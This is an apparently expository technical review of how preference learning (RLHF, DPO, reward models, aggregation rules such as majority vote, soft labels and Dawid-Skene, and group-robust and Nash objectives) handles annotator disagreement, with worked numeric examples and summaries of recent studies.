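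Even with separate votes, IPO does not always reproduce the split. At β = 0.25 it would give A 60% of the time on the sleep question, but on a question that divides people 90–10 it would give the more popular answer only 83% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with up to four possible answers and left language models to future work.

### How reward models score contested pairs

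The calculations for separate votes assume that the reward model learns to give the preferred response a small lead when annotators disagree and a large one when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether real reward models do this. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they trained separate models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. They used Bradley-Terry models for both datasets and, for HelpSteer2, also regression models that predict the helpfulness scores. They trained each type once on combined labels and once on every annotator's label separately.

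Under both treatments, the models scored the two answers nearly as far apart when annotators diverged as when they agreed. For example, the regression model trained on combined scores put an average of 1.57 points between the answers when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they diverged. For the most divisive pairs, where annotators had significant preferences on both sides, the gap was 1.34, larger than for diverging pairs as a whole.

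Keeping the labels separate made the Bradley-Terry models less confident, but no better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. On agreed pairs from MultiPref, the average probability for the answer the model favoured fell from 79% to 67%. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models separated the two kinds of pair using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5. The model trained on combined labels scored 0.458, and the one trained on separate labels scored 0.438.

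Larger reward models also clearly favoured one answer. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a published model with 27 billion parameters, gave its favoured answer a probability of 84% on pairs where annotators agreed, and still 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

One likely reason is that an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, with no separate measure of how much annotators disagree about it. An answer that half the annotators love and half dislike can get the same middling score as one that everybody finds acceptable.

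### Reward models that predict a spread

Zhang and colleagues added such an output. Their mean-and-variance reward model treats the reward for an answer as a range of values across annotators, and it works as follows:

1. For each answer, the model predicts a mean reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, which describe a normal distribution.
2. An annotator's choice depends on the difference between the rewards for A and B. This difference also has a normal distribution, with mean $\mu_A-\mu_B$ and variance $s_A^2+s_B^2-2c\,s_A s_B$. The correlation $c$ allows for the fact that people judge similar answers similarly. During training, it is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.
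3. Fixed cut-offs turn differences into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything above that is a significant preference for A. Negative differences favour B in the same way.
4. The area under the curve between two cut-offs is the predicted share of annotators who give that label. Training reduces the KL divergence between these predictions and the labels the annotators actually gave.
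5. To find contested pairs, the researchers compute $|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda(s_A+s_B)$, where $\lambda$ is a weight they chose using 500 other examples. A low value means that the spread is large compared with the lead.

Suppose A has a mean lead of 0.4 in two different pairs. In one, the standard deviation of the difference is 2, and in the other it is 0.4. The model would predict these labels:

| Label | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 0.4 |
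|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 29% | under 1% |
| A slightly better | 19% | 40% |
| Tie | 19% | 59% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 1% |
| B significantly better | 17% | 0% |

In the wide distribution, annotators really disagree, and about 60% of those with a preference choose A. In the narrow one, they hardly care, and almost nobody prefers B. A company might reasonably always give A in the narrow case but not in the wide one.

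The results on the two datasets were:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, separate labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
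| Classifier that predicts the shares of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, the new model detected contested pairs much better than the standard model and was equally accurate, meaning that it gave the higher reward to the answer an annotator had chosen just as often. The earlier mean-and-variance model, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, did not account for ties or the strength of preferences, and it treated the two answers' rewards as independent.

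An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest, since the model ranks a contested pair as more contested than an agreed one only about 62% of the time. Detecting a dispute also makes no difference if the company trains the policy on the means and ignores the spread. A's small lead then grows under a low β as before. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing contested examples from training or treating them specially, but they did not train a conversational model this way.

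Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to give an ordinary reward model some information about annotator disagreement without paying for more human labels. They had Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times and converted the results into a margin $m$, which is 0 when the judgements split five to five, 0.2 when they split six to four, and 1 when they are unanimous. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)-m\big)$, which trains the model to put a larger gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses when more of the ten judgements agree.

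Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs of answers. The correlation between the standard reward model's predictions and these estimates was 0.802 on prompts with a single correct answer and 0.572 on prompts with several. Adding the margin raised the lower correlation to 0.626 and left the higher one almost unchanged.

The improvement is small, and the test relies on guesses about how people would vote. Picking the right winner also raises a model's correlation, which can therefore be fairly high even when the model is poor at recognising a close vote. This may be why the standard model looks better here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

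### Why AI judges can miss the problem

A company might hope to notice the loss of the minority answer when it evaluates the finished model. Many evaluations have an AI judge compare the model's answers with another model's. Zhang and colleagues tested this method too, using the judging prompt from a popular benchmark, Arena-Hard. They counted how often the judge named a winner instead of declaring a tie:

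| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferences diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed, except on the most divisive pairs.

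Suppose a judge always prefers A, the brief answer about sleep, to B. It compares a model that always gives A with one that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The first model wins 40% of the comparisons and ties the rest, so the company would see losing the minority answer as an improvement.

Judges also tend to favour one side when annotators disagree. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should have refused a request, the judge preferred the complying answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When both answers were refusals, it preferred those that encouraged the user to seek professional help and marked down those that only said the model could not comply.

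Zhang and colleagues then used their five-way classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred a different answer in five of them. A company may have good reasons to want its model to refuse or ask for clarification in such cases, but the model would lose points for doing so consistently. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability.

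### Training a policy to match the vote

Xiao and colleagues took a more direct approach and changed the objective so that the best policy reproduces the reward model's split. They call this preference matching. In its simplest form, it replaces the KL penalty with the negative logarithm of the policy's own probability:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(y)-\log\pi(y)\,\big]$$

The average of $-\log\pi(y)$ is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the answers are more varied. Maximising expected reward plus this entropy is equivalent to maximising the KL-penalised objective with β = 1 and a reference model that treats all answers as equally likely. If A and B were the only possible answers, the best policy would give A 60% of the time.

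A prompt has far more than two possible responses, and most strings of tokens are gibberish. Without a reference model to discourage gibberish, the small model OPT-1.3B produced unreadable text, with a perplexity above 2,300 compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to text that is likely enough under the reference model, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

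They measured success by the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of generated answers. These are their results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, with the best version of their method:

| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 |
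| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

The policy came closer to the reward model, but its perplexity worsened somewhat. Its entropy fell, although the new term was meant to encourage variety, and its answers more than doubled in length.

The increase in length may arise because the formula applies to individual texts, while people vote on something closer to a style. Suppose there are 10 ways to word the brief answer and 1,000 ways to word the detailed one. If each brief text is 1.5 times as likely as each detailed text, as the vote seems to require, only 1.5% of the model's answers will be brief. Matching probabilities text by text can therefore reverse the majority preference between styles.

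The same issue affects the evidence for preference collapse. When Xiao and colleagues drew two answers at random from the reference model, it usually gave one a far higher probability than the other. They suspect length is the reason, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with each token. A particular detailed answer can therefore be far less likely than a particular brief one, even if the model often writes detailed answers. A fairer test would count how often the policy writes in each style and compare that with the annotators' votes. The divergence in their table compares the policy only with the reward model, so a policy could score perfectly while reproducing the reward model's errors about the vote.

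### When matching the vote is the wrong aim

Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should know about it but not assert it in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues likewise want a model's answers to match the split in human preferences only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

Suppose answer B also wrongly recommended wine before bed as a cure for insomnia, and 40 annotators chose B without noticing the error. A policy that matched the vote would give this advice to 40% of users. The policy trained with β = 0.1 would give it to fewer than 2%, so losing the minority answer would be an advantage. But if 60 annotators had chosen the answer with the bad advice, the same training would give it to 98% of users. A company therefore has to check facts by some means other than votes.

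Matching the annotators' split also works badly for refusals. If annotators vote 60–40 in favour of refusing a dangerous request, a policy that matched them would comply 40% of the time, and a persistent user would need two or three attempts on average to get an answer. The company would do better to choose a rule and apply it every time.

When several answers are acceptable, a vote on which is best may be the wrong measure. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about local life and values. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers and could accept any number of them. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had majority support. One example in the paper is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

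Chua and colleagues link this result to the country's different cultural and regional viewpoints, but the 79% is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support.

Their method does, however, show whether an answer lost because it was bad or because it was a good second choice. A comparison gives the same label in both cases. If nearly all the annotators would accept either answer about sleep, a model that always gives A does little harm. If the 40 who chose B find A useless, the same model fails a large share of its users. Both situations produce a 60–40 vote and a lead of 0.405, so to tell them apart, the company would also have to ask annotators whether each answer is acceptable.

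## Methods for combining diverging judgements

Before a company can train a model on divided votes, it has to choose a rule for combining them. Researchers call this step aggregation, and two reasonable rules can give opposite results on the same ratings. Suppose five annotators compare a brief answer with a detailed one to each of five health questions. They give a 5 if the brief answer is much better, a 1 if the detailed answer is much better, and a 3 if they have no preference. For the question about burns, the detailed answer wrongly recommends putting butter on the skin.

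| Question | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Jet lag | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Back pain | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Headache | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Burns | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Annotators 4 and 5 choose the detailed answer every time except when it contains bad advice. Five common rules turn these ratings into the following labels:

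| Question | Majority vote | Mean rating | Unanimity filter | Soft label | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Brief | 2.8 (detailed) | Dropped | 60% brief | Brief, over 99% |
| Jet lag | Brief | 3.2 (brief) | Dropped | 60% brief | Brief, over 99% |
| Back pain | Brief | 3.2 (brief) | Dropped | 60% brief | Brief, over 99% |
| Headache | Detailed | 2.4 (detailed) | Dropped | 40% brief | Brief, 99% |
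| Burns | Brief | 4.8 (brief) | Brief | 100% brief | Brief, 90% |

Majority vote discards the size of the minority and the strength of preferences, so sleep and burns get the same label. The mean takes strength into account, and on sleep the two 1s outweigh the three 4s. But it discards the spread of the ratings and gives more influence to annotators who habitually use the ends of the scale.

The unanimity filter drops four of the five questions. On the remaining question, the annotators preferred the brief answer for a reason unrelated to length, so a model trained on it could learn that people always prefer brevity.

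A soft label records the share of annotators who voted each way, and training on it has the same effect as training on every vote separately. This kind of soft label omits how strong each annotator's preference was, although a company could instead record the share of annotators who gave each of the five ratings. It also omits who cast each vote, so a company could not tell from the labels that the same two people dissented on sleep, jet lag and back pain.

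### Weighting annotators by reliability

The last column comes from a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining error-prone observations, such as several doctors' records of one patient. It estimates the true labels and each annotator's accuracy together. A simple version, with one accuracy per annotator, works like this:

1. Treat the majority verdicts as the truth and count how often each annotator matches them. To avoid treating anyone as perfect, add one imaginary right label and one imaginary wrong label to each record. Annotators 1 and 2 then have an estimated accuracy of 5/7, annotator 3 has 6/7, and annotators 4 and 5 have 3/7.
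2. Give each annotator's votes a weight of $\log\big(a/(1-a)\big)$, where $a$ is the estimated accuracy. The weights are 0.916, 0.916, 1.792, −0.288 and −0.288.
3. For each question, add the weights of those who chose the brief answer and subtract the weights of those who chose the detailed one. On headache the total is 0.616, which corresponds to a 65% probability that the brief answer is better, even though three of the five annotators chose the detailed one.
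4. Recalculate the accuracies from the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

The final accuracy estimates are 84% for annotators 1 and 2, 70% for annotator 3, and 27% for annotators 4 and 5. An accuracy below 50% gives a negative weight, so each vote by annotators 4 and 5 for the detailed answer counts as evidence for the brief one. The burns question, the only unanimous one, gets the least certain label because these two supposedly unreliable annotators agreed with the other three.

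The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true label, so it can detect an annotator who leans towards one answer. But it still assumes that every pair has one true label. This is reasonable for questions with a correct answer, such as whether to put butter on a burn, and reliability weighting is useful for them. On matters of taste, "accuracy" mostly measures agreement with the majority, so the method rates annotators who consistently hold a minority view as unreliable.

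Test questions with known answers can help separate careless labelling from real disagreement. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had nine annotators judge whether YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic were sexist, with three native speakers for each dialect. Every annotator got at least 95% of the hidden test comments right, and when comments were shown again, they repeated their earlier label 93% of the time. Yet one Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled 55% sexist. Carelessness is unlikely to explain such a large gap, given how well the annotators did on both checks. However, the test comments were clear cases, so the results show that the annotators were paying attention but not whether they judged borderline comments correctly.

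### A comparison of five rules

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the largest direct comparison of these rules on language models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using five-point scales. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three people rating each answer. The answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. On about 85% of the answers, the raters did not all choose the same point on the scale.

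Ali and colleagues then turned the 5,475 toxicity ratings into DPO training data in five ways and fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. Averaged over the seven models, toxicity changed as follows:

| Treatment of disagreement | Labels per answer | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | About three | −0.242 |
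| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | One | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | One | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | One | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | One, for a small share of answers | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues' main claim is that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 versus 0.158). But the training sets probably differed greatly in size. If raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, the unanimity filter would have left only about 260. Ali and colleagues note that this filter produced fewer examples but do not give the number of training pairs for any of the five versions.

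Some of the 53% may also come from extra training data, depending on how the pairs were formed. Participants rated one answer at a time, whereas DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. The supplement explains that the answer with the better rating became the preferred one, but not how ratings from different people were matched. Because each participant rated five answers drawn at random from 1,761, few can have rated two answers to the same prompt, so most pairs presumably compare one person's rating with another's. If two answers had three ratings each, keeping every rating could produce up to nine pairs, while a majority vote could produce only one.

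Averaging is a fairer comparison for majority voting because both start with one label per answer, although ties may have left them with different numbers of pairs. Averaging reduced toxicity 45% more than majority voting did, which suggests that minority ratings contain useful information. It also worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it discards the disagreement. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting minority ratings shift the label, and the results do not show that a model needs to be trained on the disagreement itself.

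A less toxic model doesn't necessarily match the raters better. In this dataset, taking the minority into account made the models less toxic, according to an AI judge. If the minority had been unusually tolerant, the same rule might have made the models more toxic. Two human experts agreed with the AI judge about 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 answers.

When every rating was kept, training on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point scale and 0.198 for a binary one, though the binary version also left out neutral ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's, so in this study the choice between women and men as raters made less difference than the choice between majority voting and keeping every rating. DPO also worked much better than group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning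 method that favours answers scoring above the average for their prompt. When models were trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and the other method by 0.020.

### Soft labels on contested and agreed cases

Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether soft labels help most where annotators disagree. They fine-tuned two Arabic language models to classify 6,731 comments as sexist or not. The three annotators had disagreed on about a third of the comments. Soft labels hardly changed how often the models matched the majority, but the average distance between the predicted and actual shares of "sexist" votes fell from 0.508 to 0.486, on a scale from 0 to 2.

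That small average improvement combines two opposite effects. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test set, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgements on contested comments, but in six they moved predictions further away on unanimous comments. To see how this can happen, suppose training with soft labels lowers a model's prediction from 95% to 80% on every comment it considers sexist. The distance then falls from 0.57 to 0.27 for comments that two of the three annotators called sexist, but rises from 0.10 to 0.40 for comments that all three did.

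Ideally, the model would become less certain only about contested comments, but the soft-label models were poor at recognising them. They ranked a contested comment above a unanimous one only 60% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompting a larger model worked better for predicting the vote. Asking GPT-5.6 Terra how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist gave a distance of 0.398 on the combined test set, while asking for a single verdict gave 0.467.

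English data gave a similar result for accuracy. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained classifiers on posts that three annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. With majority labels, the classifier correctly labelled 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of contested ones, and soft labels barely changed either figure. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the solution must come from better annotation, such as a graded scale of harm. But they counted the majority label as the right answer, so a model could not score higher by representing the minority. Soft labels did make the classifier less overconfident. Its average confidence in its wrong answers about posts on the border between hateful and offensive was 65%, down from 71% with majority labels.

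Both studies tested classifiers, which predict a label. A conversational model has to write an answer, and even predicting the vote perfectly would not determine which answer it should give.

### Preference learning as a voting rule

A company that trains a reward model on every vote is still choosing a rule for combining them, even if it doesn't intend to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators differ in ways not recorded in the reward model's input, ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average success against all the others.

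The reason is visible in the training loss. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of annotators who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$. At the lowest loss, leaving aside a small term that keeps the scores finite, every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{b}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of answers. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every answer, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

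With two answers, the Borda count picks the majority's choice, but adding a third answer can change the result. Suppose answer C is a badly written version of the detailed answer B. Sixty annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. The Borda count then picks B, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A.

| Answer | Share who prefer it, by opponent | Average | Reward model's score |
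|---|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | −0.30 |
| B (detailed) | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0 |
| C (detailed, badly written) | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −1.55 |

The reward model now scores B above A, and its scores imply that only 42% of annotators prefer A to B, although 60% still do. The ranking changed because the company added C to the comparisons, and B does better against C than A does. The scores therefore depend on which other answers the earlier model happened to write.

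Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts also give annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences (strategic voting). If the 60 annotators who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Giving annotators different instructions causes the same problem as differences in their tastes. In a dataset from Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. A model trained on both sets of labels preferred it 25% of the time. A version that predicted a range of scores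 for each answer, and judged the answer by the bottom of its range, reduced this to 13%.

### When the minority cares more

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, and that we could measure how much each answer is worth to them on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
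| 40 people | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Suppose 60 annotators slightly prefer response A and 40 strongly prefer response B. Always giving A follows the majority but provides much less value on average than always giving B. If the 60 cared a great deal and the 40 hardly at all, A would be better on average, but the vote would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when such differences are hidden, no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average value from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has.

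Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms students who need the money. The two rankings do agree if people's values for each answer vary around its average independently and in the same way. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because low-income students care far more about one particular answer than about the others.

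Inconsistent choices can, oddly, reveal some of the missing strength. Suppose each person chooses A with probability $\sigma\big(k(v_A-v_B)\big)$, where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the values of the two answers to that person and $k$ measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more. People with a slight preference then choose the other answer fairly often, and people with a strong preference rarely do. In the example above, A's share of the votes would be:

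| Consistency $k$ | A's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 60% |

At $k=10$, B wins because the 60 people who slightly prefer A often vote for B. As people become more consistent, the vote reflects only which option each person prefers, not how strongly, and A wins.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) used this model of choice in *Distortion of AI Alignment* to calculate how much average value a training method can lose. They define distortion as the highest average value any policy could achieve, divided by the average value the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. Always giving A in the example produces a ratio of 0.66/0.40, or 1.65. For large $k$, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $k/2$. Nash learning, described below, achieves this bound, while the distortion of RLHF and DPO can be at least about $k$ even without a KL penalty.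 With the penalty, their distortion can grow exponentially with $k$ or be unbounded, depending on how the company chooses which pairs to compare. These are worst-case bounds, so ordinary training may lose far less.

Annotators can give ratings instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained to predict ratings by least squares learns the average value of each answer. But this approach requires one annotator's 0.9 to mean the same as another's, and it encourages annotators to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

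### Objectives that keep groups apart

Training can also keep the groups separate instead of merging their votes. The table shows the results that several objectives would produce for the groups of 60 and 40 people. These results ignore the KL penalty except in the group-robust version of DPO, where the reference model gives A and B equally often.

| Objective | Share of answers that are A | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Average value |
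|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 100% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| MaxMin | 44% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Group-robust DPO | 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Highest average value | 0% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Personalised answers | 60%, each to someone who prefers it | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes sorting annotators into groups, training a reward model for each group, and then improving the policy for whichever group is worst off:

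$$\max_\pi\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(y)\big]$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$. This protects a neglected minority, but it requires several reward models and enough data to train each of them. It can also lower the value to one group by much more than it raises the value to another. Compared with always giving B, MaxMin raises the value to the 60 by 0.04 and lowers the value to the 40 by 0.36.

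A more technical objection is that the groups' scores have no common zero point. Adding 0.5 to all of the 40 people's scores would not change any predicted choice, but it would make the 40 appear more satisfied, and MaxMin would then give A every time. Engineers therefore have to decide how to compare the groups' scores, because the comparison data does not determine this.

Group-robust optimisation avoids separate reward models. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies it to DPO by giving more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. If one group always chooses A and another always chooses B, their losses are equal only when the policy favours neither, so each answer gets 50%, even if one group has 99 people and the other has one. The method requires a group label for each annotator, and it can give too much weight to a group whose loss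 is high because its choices are noisy, not because the policy neglects it. A group that chooses at random has a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the policy does, so its weight would keep growing.

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) then searches for a policy whose answers no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the example with the badly written answer C, this policy always gives A, because A beats both B and C. If the votes instead form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, all by the same margin, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. Training is more complicated because the policy has to compete against another policy, often a version of itself. When there are only two answers, the policy still always gives the one the majority prefers.

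Personalised reward models take information about the user, such as past ratings or a profile, as an extra input. They do best in the table because everyone gets the answer they prefer. But the company needs data about each user, and a personalised model could keep recommending wine before bed to someone who once liked that advice. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that good personalisation doesn't show that a model represents a population, since predicting one user's preferences is a different task from reproducing how preferences vary among many people.

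The people personalisation is meant to help may be the hardest to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings on 46 datasets. Prediction error was higher for annotators who disagreed more with the rest. On a five-point scale, squared error was about 0.4 higher for each additional standard deviation of disagreement. The number of ratings an annotator had given made no significant difference. However, Lowmanstone and colleagues did not separate people with consistent minority views from careless annotators, who also disagree with everyone and are impossible to predict.

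Modelling every annotator also takes a lot of resources. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites one dataset with more than 8,000 annotators, and another in which some annotators labelled 3 examples and others 4,800. It instead groups annotators who tend to give the same labels, and trains the model to predict each group's majority label. In the table of ratings at the start, annotators 4 and 5 would form a group. This method would treat their agreement as a sign of a shared view, whereas Dawid-Skene treats it as a sign that they are unreliable.

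Across 40 datasets for tasks such as detecting hate speech, Belay and colleagues found that this worked better than majority voting or modelling each annotator separately. But they measured success against majority labels, so the improvement doesn't show that the model preserved minority views.

Demographic groups are easier to define than groups based on agreement, but annotators may not disagree along demographic lines. In Ali and colleagues' study, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within groups such as women, conservatives or Black participants. An objective that assumes one preference per group would still ignore the disagreement within each group.

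### Counting acceptable answers

Chua and colleagues object that methods such as MaxMin-RLHF and personalised training can model different preferences and still choose one answer per prompt. In their Malaysian study, most prompts had more than one answer with majority support. They argue that asking annotators to pick a winner helps create the consensus that the training then assumes.

Their comparison of counting rules illustrates this. When they chose one winner per prompt, the first answer won 57 times, the second 36 times and the third 14 times. When they counted every answer that at least two of the three participants had accepted, the totals were 79, 80 and 73. The gap in wins may partly reflect how ties were broken, since 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place. The second answer was accepted more often overall than the first (220 times to 212) but won far less often, as would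 be expected if ties usually went to the first answer. Even so, choosing one winner per prompt is a poor guide to what people would accept, because it can make nearly equal answers look far apart.

Counting acceptances would also help in the example of the 60 people and the 40. If people accept any answer worth at least 0.4 to them, the 60 accept both answers and the 40 accept only B. All 100 then accept B, and the company learns this without measuring how strongly anyone prefers one answer to the other.

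When both answers have wide support, the company can choose how to handle the disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims: covering the range of views people hold, following a perspective the user specifies, and matching how common each view is. For the sleep question, the model could give a short list and offer a full plan, follow the user's request for more or less detail, or give answer A 60% of the time. The first two serve an individual user better than a random draw between the answers, and neither requires the company to decide which answer is right.

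Acceptance votes also depend on how easily each person is satisfied. Chua and colleagues' participants accepted between 1.33 and 2.69 of the three answers on average. Someone who accepts every answer adds one vote to each and so has no influence on the result, while a more demanding annotator can decide it.

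## How repeated retraining magnifies a majority preference

One round of training can preserve the 60–40 split over the sleep answers. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and β is 1, the best policy gives A 60% of the time. Repeated training can still push A's share close to 100%, even if none of the 100 annotators changes their vote. This can happen through the reference model or the training data.

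### When each round starts from the last

The effect of the KL penalty depends on which model the engineers freeze as the reference. If they always use the policy from the end of the previous round, each round multiplies the odds of A against B again. After $t$ rounds, the odds are

$$\frac{\pi_t(A)}{\pi_t(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\times 1.5^{\,t/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_t$ the policy after round $t$. With β = 1 and an even start, A's share is:

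| Rounds | Reference is the previous policy | Reference is always the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% |
| 5 | 88% | 60% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |

Further rounds change nothing if the reference model stays fixed, because every round has the same best policy. But if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as a single round at β = 0.1.

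A narrower majority has the same effect, but more slowly. With a 51–49 vote, the model gives A 60% of the time after ten rounds and 88% after fifty. The original model's preference also matters less with each round. Even if it gives A only 1% of the time, a 60–40 vote for A makes A more common than B in the twelfth round.

Engineers could easily miss how far the model has moved, because the KL divergence between one policy and the next is only about 0.02 in the first round and smaller after that. By the tenth round, the divergence from the original model is 0.61.

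If each round restarts from the pretrained model, as Meta's apparently did for Llama 3, the reference model for DPO is presumably the newly fine-tuned one. This reference model can still change between rounds, because the previous round's policy generated many of the examples used to fine-tune it.

### When the model trains on its own winning answers

Suppose the model writes two answers to the sleep question, an annotator picks one, and the company retrains the model to imitate the picks. If A's share is $p$, both answers are brief with probability $p^2$, and the annotator can only pick a brief one. With probability $2p(1-p)$ the pair contains one answer of each style, and the brief one wins 60% of the time. The new share is

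$$p_{\text{new}}=p^2+0.6\times 2p(1-p)=1.2p-0.2p^2$$

From an even start, this gives:

| Rounds | A's share | Pairs with both styles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
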